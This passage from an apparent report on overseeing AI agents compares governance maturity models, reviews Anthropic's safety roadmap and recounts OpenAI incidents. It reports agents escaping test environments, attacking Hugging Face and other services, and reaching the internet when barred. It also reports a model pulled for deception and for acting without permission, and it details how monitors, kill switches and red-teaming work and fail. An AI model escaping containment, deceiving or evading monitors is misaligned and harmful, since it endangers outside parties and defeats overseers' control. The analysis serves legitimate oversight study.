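The models broadly follow the same order as the 1980s software scale, from improvised practice to written rules to continuous measurement, and for similar reasons. An organisation can't monitor an agent it doesn't know about, and it can't set an alarm for unusual behaviour until there is some agreement on what is usual.

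The same level number means different things in different models. OWASP's level 2 is the third of four steps and includes human approval of high-impact decisions, while level 2 for Prakash and colleagues is the second of four and means access controls and logging. The insurer therefore learns very little when a supplier says it is "at level 2" without naming the model.

OWASP's model and the health-care model differ more at their highest levels. OWASP's highest level describes stronger oversight, while the health-care model's describes a central orchestrator that sets priorities, coordinates agents across the hospital and resolves their conflicts. At the level below that, agents share knowledge and context. These two health-care levels largely describe more capable and more connected agents, so the scale mixes autonomy with maturity. A hospital with a dozen separate agents, each closely supervised,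 would rank below one whose agents work together, even if the second hospital understood its agents less well.

That could push a hospital in a bad direction. Prakash and colleagues themselves cite research in which a few specialised agents improved performance but teams of more than four or five could do worse, because coordination took too much effort. Vendors' ladders tend to have the same bias, for the simpler reason that vendors sell agents. Microsoft's, for example, runs from experimentation to "agent-first operation", according to *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026).

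### What the simulations can show

Acharya simulated five business scenarios at each of the five maturity levels, using 750 runs. Simulated organisations at levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents, a 94.3% lower sprawl index and a 32.6% higher effective task completion rate than those at level 1. The differences between levels were statistically significant, with very large effect sizes.

However, no real organisation took part, and the maturity level was a setting in the simulation. The program must contain rules for how the level changes what happens in a run, and the 96.4% follows from those rules.

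Suppose a programmer writes a simpler simulation of the insurer, in which claims agents attempt 100 wrong payments per run. The programmer assumes that oversight catches each wrong payment with a probability of 10% at level 1 and 90% at level 4. On average, 90 wrong payments get through at level 1 and 10 at level 4. That is 89% fewer incidents, but the reduction follows directly from the catch rates the programmer assumed.

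The statistics will look very strong. The count varies by chance from run to run, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3. Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, here (90 − 10) / 3, or about 27. Researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. More runs would make the result more statistically significant. But if real approvers at level 4 catch only 30% of wrong payments, the true reduction is 22%, and no number of runs could reveal that, because the 90% was an input.

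Simulations are often less direct than this. A programmer might assume only that a register makes duplicate agents easier to find, that fewer duplicates mean fewer conflicting actions, and that fewer conflicts mean fewer incidents. The size of the final effect could surprise the programmer, but it would still follow from those assumptions. Only evidence from real companies could show whether registers do make duplicates easier to find.

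Prakash and colleagues tested UALM by simulating six months of random events at three invented health-care organisations, one small, one medium and one large. They ran each organisation under four conditions: no governance, a register alone, a light version of the NIST framework, and UALM. They acknowledge that every event probability, detection rate and adoption curve was an assumption. In the simulation, UALM reduced incidents by 56 to 63% compared with no governance.

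It also beat the light NIST version on all seven measures, with the biggest advantages in removing old credentials, logging the agents' use of tools, and limiting the patient information they handled. But the paper acknowledges that the comparison conditions did not explicitly represent UALM's lifecycle automation, policy enforcement and protection of patient data. A design with a mechanism for removing credentials will naturally do better on that measure than a design without one.

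Varying the model's parameters still gave a reduction of 56 to 63% in the worst case, so the result doesn't depend on one exact figure. But the model assumes that the controls work, so it can't show that they would work in a hospital. In one variation, the simulated organisations stalled partway through adopting UALM, and about 80% of the benefit disappeared. If the same proportion is lost for incidents, a reduction of around 60% would shrink to about 12%.

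This is the more useful finding, though it also depends on the assumptions. A health-care manager could conclude that a half-finished programme may deliver much less than half the benefit, and so plan to finish a few controls before starting others. The simulation offers much less support for the maturity levels. Only organisations under UALM reached level 2, and they did so in 18 to 21% of runs. Prakash and colleagues read this as preliminary evidence that the levels can be used to tell good governance from bad. But the same team designed UALM, the levels and the simulation, so some agreement between them was likely from the start.

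There is little field evidence on agents. The work that Naik and colleagues list includes an interview study that placed 12 companies on a six-level scale and a model of AI-assisted software development based on one practitioner's experience over four months. Interviews can show whether companies recognise themselves in the levels, but to learn whether the levels predict anything, researchers would have to rate more organisations and then count their failures.

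### Do the levels fit the ways agents fail?

Telukunta and colleagues object that most of these models measure whether governance activities exist and how widely an organisation has adopted them. A firm can therefore earn a high level by having a review board, a policy and a dashboard, even if none of them would prevent the failures its agents are prone to.

Their own framework, CASE, separates four scales at which things go wrong and assigns an established discipline to each:

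| Scale | Discipline | What might go wrong at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Control theory, the study of how feedback keeps a system on target | An agent gradually drifts from the claims policy |
| Many agents | Complex adaptive systems, the study of how group behaviour arises from local interactions | One agent writes a false rule into shared memory and the others follow it |
| People and agents | Cybernetics, here the study of what a supervisor can and can't control | Approvers receive more odd cases than they can judge and wave them through |
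| The whole fleet | Reliability engineering, the practice of running large software services | A faulty update reaches all 40 agents and nobody can reverse it |

The insurer's approval rule might contain the first failure but not the second. Testing each agent separately wouldn't help much either. Telukunta and colleagues cite experiments in which groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents, playing repeated coordination games, developed shared conventions and collective biases that no single agent had.

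The proposed test for the third scale comes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who argued that a regulator needs at least as many kinds of response as there are kinds of disturbance. In CASE, the variety of situations that people can handle, multiplied by the help they get from their tools, must at least equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. If the insurer's approvers can reliably judge 20 kinds of unusual claim and the agents produce 200, software that sorts and screens claims has to extend the approvers' reach tenfold. Hardly anyone could measure these quantities exactly, but even a rough estimate would expose an approval step that provides no real oversight.

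CASE also offers a finer control than a kill switch. Reliability engineers give a service an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate over a period. Telukunta and colleagues apply the same idea to the quality of agents' decisions. The insurer might tolerate ten wrong payments a month. As the agents used up that allowance, the limit on what they could pay without approval would fall, then rise again after a good month.

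The older models can be defended on good grounds. Several of them do start from ways of failing. Acharya's five patterns of sprawl are failures, and unmonitored delegation chains are a failure of agents in combination. The health-care design has a layer for conflicts between agents. OWASP's grid is meant to test whether governance suits the agent, though it matches oversight to the type of agent and has no separate tier for groups of agents. One could also argue that an organization has to know which agents it has before it can choose governance that suits them. An insurer that doesn't know it has two claims agents sharing a memory can't choose the right science for governing them.

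The objection still applies to how the levels are written. "Periodic monitoring" and "a named owner" describe activities, and an assessor could tick both without asking what the monitoring would catch. The insurer can fix this without adopting CASE. It could name the failure each practice should prevent, then stage that failure in a drill. For example, it could plant a false rule in the agents' shared memory on a test system and see whether anyone notices.

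CASE states its conclusions more confidently than its evidence warrants. It sorts publicly documented agent failures by layer and finds that 82% involved more than one, but it defines the layers itself, and different boundaries could give a different percentage. It also finds that none of 22 tools fully covered the problems of interacting agents, and that all 35 public deployments it scored fell into the lowest of its maturity bands. Oversight may really be that poor, but companies publish little about their internal controls, and a scorer who relies on public sources may count an undisclosed control as a missing one. Because all 35 deployments are in the same band, their scores also can't show whether better oversight on the CASE scale is associated with fewer failures.

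## What has a published safety roadmap achieved at a frontier developer?

Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, lists dated safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and keeps a public log of what happens to each (Anthropic, 2026). The list began in February 2026 and had included twelve goals by 24 November, counting later additions. Anthropic considered six complete, had retired one after doing part of it, and was still working on five. That is a good record for nine months, though Anthropic chose the goals and graded the results itself. The goal closest to agent oversight isn't due until 1 January 2027.

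### From gates to goals

The roadmap is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. From September 2023, the policy defined levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and matched them to safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the Centre for the Governance of AI's blog, points out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same level without equivalent ones. Many readers still took the pause for a firm promise, and Anthropic didn't correct them.

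Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the general promise to pause but kept existing safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It therefore separated its own commitments, which hold whatever competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Protection against theft by state-level hackers, for example, became an industry recommendation.

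Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. One is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs. According to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), the company clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other cases. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, it states that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

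The roadmap and a regular Risk Report were meant to make up for some of what version 3.0 removed. Anthropic says the roadmap sets public goals, "not hard commitments". The policy requires Anthropic to maintain the roadmap, publish a redacted version, report whether it met each goal, and discuss changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports. Anthropic also says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it.

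### How Anthropic builds a goal

A typical goal has a target date, a test of completion and a statement of how confident Anthropic is of meeting it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of closed goals, includes a clear example concerning red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic already pays outsiders who find "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model past its safeguards. In February it set out to build an internal method at least as good at this as all the participants in that bounty programme put together. The details were as follows:

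- **Target date:** 1 January 2027.
- **Test:** a report on whether the internal findings are more substantial, taken together, than those of the bounty programme. The targets are the classifiers (filters) that block help with chemical and biological weapons.
- **Confidence:** moderate, because Anthropic had a technical plan but considered this a research problem whose progress is hard to predict.

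The statement of confidence is a useful addition to an ordinary roadmap because it helps outsiders tell an ambitious target from a formality. The two goals due on 1 April 2026 were to choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects and to write an internal report. Anthropic was "highly confident" about both. Meeting them was a reasonable start, but it could show little about whether public goals get difficult work done.

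Tests of completion also vary in strictness. For its broadest security goal, Anthropic has a list of improvements to its internal systems and aims to achieve "a strong majority" of them by July 2027. In the same passage, it says that security depends on the weakest link. Anthropic could therefore meet its goal and still leave the one gap an attacker needs. The 80% rule had the same problem with the insurer's payment approvals. A stricter test would name the few improvements that Anthropic cannot skip.

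### What happened to each goal

The table covers the roadmap from its first version, dated 19 February, to 24 November 2026. The latest log entries are from 19 October.

| Goal | Original date | Changed date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin ambitious ("moonshot") security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Complete: two projects under way by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | None | Complete on 29 March; follow-up goal dropped on 5 May |
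| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | None | Complete: published on 10 June |
| Uphold Claude's constitution (alignment) | 1 October 2026 | None; wording changed on 10 July | Retired on 19 October, partly done |
| Find jailbreaks better than the bounty programme does | 1 January 2027 | None | Complete on 6 October |
| Automate investigations of attacks that misuse Claude | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
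| Move toward "eyes on everything" in internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | None | Open; two areas added on 19 October |
| Mock secure research environment, first phase (set 2 April) | 15 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Prototype for verifying a model's outputs (set 2 April) | 30 September 2026 | None | Complete, by Anthropic's account |
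| Proposal on embedded outside evaluators (set 19 October) | 15 December 2026 | None | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development (set 19 October) | 15 January 2027 | None | Open |

The red-teaming goal is the clearest success. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties it had run between April and September. On eight bounty questions, each tried against three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

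This is strong evidence, with some limits. The comparison covered only the biological weapons classifiers, although the goal had also mentioned chemical weapons. The 24 comparisons reuse the same eight questions, so they amount to fewer than 24 separate tests. Beating the best submission also doesn't show that the system finds as wide a variety of jailbreaks as a crowd would. Anthropic has promised a fuller account, which could settle these points.

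The record is more mixed for the two security projects. In the first, Anthropic planned to build a very small copy of its main working systems under extreme security, to learn how the security would affect productivity. The first phase required an inventory of components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines by 15 May. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September because it wanted the staff to work on its company-wide security goal. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years.

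By October the company had built prototype environments, listed the controls it would need and begun putting them into production. It had done little on physical security, which the original project description included, but it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, despite its earlier scepticism. The delay therefore looks more like a change of priorities than an attempt to drop the project quietly.

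The second project addresses the risk that an attacker secretly alters or replaces a model inside Anthropic's systems. A prototype now checks that outputs come from a specific set of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. While building it, Anthropic began digitally signing all model text sent within its systems, which exposed one rare, harmless fault. The company considers the goal met, but the original goal was a way to "provably" sign outputs. Anthropic now aims for high assurance by any of several methods, which may be the better engineering choice but is an easier standard to meet.

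The data-retention goal concerned customers whose data Anthropic agrees not to keep. If it made the same agreement with every customer, misuse would be much harder to detect. Anthropic finished its report three days early. It had said that within six weeks it would either set a new goal or announce that it would not, and on 5 May it announced that it would not set one. It had begun a major project on the subject and thought its other internal processes were enough to drive that project. This met the goal as written, since either answer was allowed, but it left outsiders with no date by which to judge the project.

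The policy goal was the easiest for outsiders to check, because anyone can confirm that the resulting Advanced AI Framework exists. The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight* dates it to 10 June, three weeks before the deadline. In the framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes rules for large developers, which according to the newspaper's summary include independent testing and penalties tied to global revenue. The goal also required the proposals to be "ambitious", which is a matter of opinion.

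### The alignment goal

Claude's constitution is the document in which Anthropic describes the kind of entity it wants Claude to be and the principles it should follow. The goal of upholding it had several parts, with these results:

| Part of the goal | Stated confidence | Result reported in October |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution up to date | Moderate | Done |
| Check a representative sample of training data and rewards against it | Moderate | Done at first, then no longer routinely |
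| Assess models' behaviour, also using interpretability (methods for examining a model's inner workings) | High for the rest, moderate for interpretability | Done |
| Thoroughly attack its own arguments that the models are aligned | Apparently high | Done less extensively than intended |

Anthropic's results were the reverse of its forecasts. It was less confident about interpretability, which became an important part of its assessments. It fell short on tests of its own arguments, such as deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its assessments catch them. These tests don't depend mainly on interpretability, so they seem to belong with the work in which Anthropic had high confidence. One case isn't enough to judge a forecaster, but it suggests that getting people to spend time on a known method can be harder than the research.

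Anthropic stopped its routine check of training data because the check had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. This is a sensible use of the plan-do-check-act cycle, provided the check could find problems. It was meant to catch violations that Claude could detect in a sample of the data, so it might have missed subtle or rare ones. Anthropic could test the check by hiding known violations in the data and counting how many it finds.

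In July, Anthropic also reworded its promise to update the public constitution. The deadline had been within 90 days of "relevant internal updates", and is now within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the updated version. If Anthropic revised the text on 1 March and first deployed a model trained on it on 1 June, the public version could have been due on 30 May under the old wording, but would be due on 30 August under the new one. Anthropic called the change a clarification, and the new wording may describe what the company always meant, but the later starting point gives it more time.

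On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the whole goal while it considered which goals would be most effective for alignment. It kept only the promise to update the public constitution. As a result, in late November alignment was the only one of the roadmap's four main areas without a dated goal. Because Anthropic gave different reasons for different parts, outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from rethinking what was useful and how much from not getting the work done. Under the policy, Anthropic is meant to avoid weakening goals because it didn't get the work done.

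### "Eyes on everything"

The goal closest to agent oversight is about monitoring Anthropic's own AI development. By 1 January 2027, the company aims to have comprehensive, central records of all its critical AI development activities and to use AI to check them for problems such as security threats, worrying behaviour by insiders (human or AI), and training that conflicts with the constitution.

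Anthropic has good reason to want this. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi) discusses a list of complaints from the critic Nathan Calvin, which includes the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. An agent with that much responsibility could change how its successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about their safety. The August 2026 Risk Report also covers a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, which *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists among the topics of a review.

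In the insurer's terms, the goal covers logging and monitoring. It would help Anthropic notice and reconstruct what an agent did, but it wouldn't by itself require anyone to approve a risky action or give anyone a way to stop it. It depends on an inventory of agents, because an agent that a team starts outside the central system will leave no record to review. Someone also has to decide which activities count as "critical".

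Using AI to read the records is probably unavoidable at this scale, but a reviewer built on the same model as the agent might share its blind spots or, in the worst case, help conceal what it did. Anthropic raises a similar concern in its recommendations to the industry, arguing that once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, developers should consider carefully whether those systems have manipulated key evidence.

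The date may also fall later than Anthropic would like. Anthropic thinks it plausible that AI could fully automate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027", and it expects to have achieved an "eyes on everything" state by then. The January goal is only to move toward that state. To show its progress, Anthropic could publish the share of agent activity that its records cover. It could also have a team secretly run a harmless rogue agent and report how long the monitors took to find it. The red-teaming result is convincing largely because that goal included a similar numerical comparison.

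Anthropic's proposal on embedded evaluators is due earlier, on 15 December. These are independent experts who work inside a developer with deeper access than outside testers usually get. The proposal must cover their funding, access and independence. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei made such evaluators one of five principles for legislation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay could be a preview of the proposal, but Anthropic had not yet marked the goal as met in its log in late November.

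### Who decides whether Anthropic succeeded?

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic designed the comparison behind the red-teaming result, and verdicts such as "broadly achieved" are its own. Of the seven goals it has closed, outsiders can fully check only the policy proposals. They can also read the constitution and the published model assessments, but they can't see the data-retention report or the security prototypes.

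Anthropic redacts the public roadmap to protect its intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers. These are legitimate reasons, especially for security goals, but redaction makes some of the most important work the hardest to verify. The full version is available to all full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Staff can therefore notice if the public account is misleading, and they can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

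Outside reviewers have so far concentrated on the Risk Reports. For example, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the February report's section on automated research. Anthropic also plans to commission a review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewer might confirm that Anthropic maintained its roadmap, but will not assess whether the roadmap's goals were good or made anything safer.

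### Did rigid commitments do more harm than good?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defends it on two main grounds. The first is that the old commitments distorted the company's judgement. Because declaring a model dangerous could force an expensive pause, the people assessing it were under pressure to find it safe.

According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the company determined on 10 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. There is no sign that the February judgement was dishonest, but a company would understandably prefer that less depend on such a judgement.

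The removal can also support the opposite conclusion, because a threshold that is about to become burdensome might change what a company does. The log contains a smaller example from 2024, when Anthropic completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra time had produced better evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months. The rigid deadline may have encouraged rushed work, but it also made the delay obvious.

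Karnofsky also argues that specific, achievable public goals force a company to coordinate. Many safety measures need help from busy people in different departments, and a goal with a date and the leadership's support gives them a reason to make time. The red-teaming result and the security work that resumed after its delay fit this account well. The data-retention decision fits less well, because Anthropic concluded that a public date wouldn't help. The public date for the alignment goal also didn't produce all of the promised testing.

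This evidence doesn't show what Anthropic would have done without a roadmap. Anthropic sells Claude to businesses and has strong reasons besides the roadmap to prevent jailbreaks and theft. Comparing similar projects with and without public dates would help isolate the roadmap's effect, as would accounts from the teams whose priorities it changed.

Williams and Freund were negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks now that the pause is gone, although they doubt it would ever have paused. They prefer honesty about this to a promise the company wouldn't keep, and they value the roadmap because its near-term goals make progress easier to assess. The table supports this last point, since it shows that a date moved, why it moved and what happened next. Readers couldn't track an undated promise to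 improve security in this way.

They also suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. Guaranteed staff might have prevented the May delay to the first security project, but they would have been unavailable for work that Anthropic considered more urgent.

### Does anything bind?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) advises readers to treat the new policy as a plan of action. Anthropic can change it at any time and decides for itself whether its argument for a model's safety is strong enough. The policy has no release gate for finished models. Mowshowitz also points out that the promises to delay don't cover the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has a strong competitor with weaker safeguards.

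The table supports his main point. Anthropic moved one goal, declined to replace another and retired a third, and its policy set no penalty for any of these decisions. No goal was a condition for training or releasing a model. A roadmap can include such conditions, as the retailer's did for larger claims. Anthropic's policy could require "eyes on everything" before its largest training runs, but it does not.

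Non-binding goals can still have an effect, and Mowshowitz expected the roadmap to have some influence on the company. The company has completed six goals, one of them almost three months early, although nobody could force it to.

He also objected that the goals tied to automated AI research left out its central danger, which is that AI systems might improve too fast for anyone to keep them under control. The October goal on the pace of AI development partly addresses this, since Anthropic now accepts that speed could become an important risk. But the goal only requires Anthropic to publish a policy proposal or explain why it hasn't, so Anthropic could meet it without slowing its own work.

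The company did slow down shortly afterwards. According to Mathur, it delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, began reassigning over 100 more people to safety work, and repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company had no general duty to pause, and did so at some commercial cost. But no roadmap goal had called for the delay, and the executives who chose it could have decided against it.

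### Have other developers followed?

Anthropic hopes other developers will publish their own roadmaps, and Williams and Freund expressed the same hope in March. By then, 11 other companies had adopted safety frameworks similar to the Responsible Scaling Policy. These frameworks typically describe which dangers a company tests for and which safeguards it will apply, but they don't necessarily include a list of dated improvements with published results. It is unclear how many of those companies have since published such a list. Williams and Freund worried that some might loosen their commitments as Anthropic did, without adopting the reporting that Anthropic added to compensate.

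## How do incidents change the way developers oversee their agents?

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after its agents escaped environments that should have contained them, and it held back work until it had changed its practice. Unlike the goals in Anthropic's roadmap, these changes were not scheduled. Between July and November, OpenAI got quicker at noticing an escape and built a faster way to stop one. It is less clear whether it got better at preventing escapes, because nearly all the figures come from the company and cover very few cases.

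### The July attack and the first pause

In July, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI didn't notice the attack and learned of it from Hugging Face, Martin (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*.

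OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later let work resume case by case, through a more restricted route. In August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had also paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for its results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

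Besides the attack, OpenAI was responding to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in the company's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI saw the changes as part of a wider tightening of standards. Some of the changes might therefore have come without the attack, though probably not so quickly.

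Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new monitoring rules:

- **Coverage:** all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, use tools. For Astra, the rules cover all use of tools.
- **Alerts:** OpenAI aims to issue one within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing.
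- **Stopping:** when an alert suggests a serious breach, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- **Cost:** about 20% on top of the computing power that the monitored models use.

The stopping rule matters most, because it makes a pause the default when staff are unsure. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* also reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said people could not proceed with their work until it met the company's new security standards. In August outsiders could not tell whether any of these measures worked, but they could measure the next incident against the 30-minute limits.

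### September: a quick alert and a slow stop

The next incident came almost five weeks later, on 20 September. An agent in training had to work out who had written a blog post. Its environment should have had no internet access, but the agent questioned an outside chatbot.

OpenAI's monitoring raised a top-priority alert at 10:02 and a person acknowledged it at 10:05, according to Infobae's *OpenAI creó un sistema para frenar a sus modelos de IA* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until someone stopped it by hand at 12:34. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as admitting there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

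Under the August rule, staff should have paused the run by 10:32 unless they had shown that the alert was false. If the rule covered this run, as its wording suggests, OpenAI overran its own limit by about two hours. Humphrey judged a software organisation by whether it kept to its procedures in a crisis, and OpenAI did badly by that standard here. According to Teknófilo's *Un agente de IA de OpenAI burló el aislamiento del entorno*, a later review also found earlier warning signs that the monitoring had not treated as seriously as OpenAI intended.

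OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and all other tool use by its most capable models. Before restarting, OpenAI had to validate its fixes and finish another round of attacks on its own systems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). It also abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one. The pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI itself judged that it had met its conditions for restarting.

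### Did improvement fail?

There is a good case that it took an incident to expose the weaknesses in OpenAI's oversight. OpenAI had spent part of the summer strengthening its research environments and attacking them to find weaknesses, but an agent still escaped the next month. The automatic stop failed in the first publicly known case where it was needed. A drill with a harmless agent might have exposed that fault safely.

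But detection had improved. In July it depended on the victim, whereas in September OpenAI's own monitoring caught the escape while it was happening. OpenAI also published an account within five days. However, containment had failed again, and stopping the agent worked much less well than the written rule implied.

The lesser harm in September is poor evidence for or against the idea that oversight improved. The July agents were taking a hacking test and the September agent was looking up a blogger, so they would probably have done different amounts of damage even under identical oversight.

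In the plan-do-check-act cycle, an incident is an unplanned check. The cycle can still be working when a check gives a bad result, but it would have failed if OpenAI had closed the gap, restarted training and changed nothing else.

### Fixing a fault and changing the process

OpenAI closed the gap. Teknófilo reports that the company added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented this escape. That fixes one fault, but it doesn't explain why a recently strengthened environment still had the gap, or why an agent kept running for hours after an alert.

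Ordinary firms distinguish between fixing a fault and changing the process that allowed it. If one of an insurer's claims agents pays the wrong person because of an outdated address, the insurer can fix the fault by correcting the address. To change its process, it also has to ask how the payment got past approval and check its other claims agents for the same weakness.

OpenAI's clearest process change is Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs, which it announced in November. Within 35 seconds of receiving an order to stop a job, Control Room cuts off the job's access to further model output, even if the job's own software doesn't respond to the order. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests until it is working again. By 11 November, this last protection covered research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

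Control Room covers only internal research. OpenAI says its public products run on more centralised infrastructure, where it has already tested withdrawing a model quickly. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent test of the stop time, and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many false alerts have led to a stop.

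OpenAI also changed how it looks for gaps. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. It would be useful to know how many gaps these teams find for every one that an agent finds during ordinary work. If the process is improving, the teams should find a growing share of the gaps.

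OpenAI had already built tests from a model's failures earlier in the year. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post from July, describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and gave to a limited number of its staff. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI withdrew access and created the new tests, which it can also run on future models.

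thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises the pause but doubts that this approach will be enough. He argues that repeated trial and correction can work if a developer uses it to find the underlying problem, and is dangerous if the developer only patches each new symptom. If models tend to get round restrictions whenever that helps them finish a task, he doesn't accept catching them each time as a lasting solution. The objection applies to Control Room as well, since it can stop a model but does nothing to make the model less inclined to try.

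### From safety cases to a three-stage review

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. OpenAI called the safety case an "aspirational north star" and conceded that one for an AI model could not easily be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power.

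Under the guidelines, developers should clean up training data, avoid rewarding models for cheating, and track whether models can tell that they are being tested, with thresholds that block further work. The guidelines also call for records that nobody can alter, and for an alert that reaches a person on call and pauses the run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The automatic pause had failed eight days earlier. The guidelines cover training only, so they don't apply once employees or customers start using a model.

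By 11 November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. About six weeks earlier, this had been only a goal. How much the requirement achieves depends on how strict the approvers are, and outsiders could judge that better if OpenAI reported how many safety cases the approvers send back.

The 18 November post describes a review that also covers the later stages:

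| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in sealed-off environments | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for practical work | The model's alignment, limits on the systems around it, and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | The model's alignment and limits on the systems around it |

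A model has to pass a safety review to enter the next stage. In the middle stage, employees can give a model access to the open internet, internal messages and the company's code. OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. That wording does not require either body to examine every decision.

There is some evidence that OpenAI will hold a model back. In late September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and had continued with tasks without asking permission, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. However, chief executive Sam Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Safety and commercial interest both favoured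 cancelling the release, so a model that customers want but reviewers reject would be a tougher test.

### Anthropic's response

After OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Anthropic reported that its own models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations. It halted its external cyber evaluations but saw no need to pause work on its most capable models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic argued in August that its safeguards were strong enough, citing a 186-page risk report.

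By the end of November, Anthropic had gone further, delaying pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Mathur reports his explanation that Anthropic had raised the standards it must meet before training begins, which makes the delay a gate rather than a reaction to an incident. The summer's breaches may still have influenced the new standards, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

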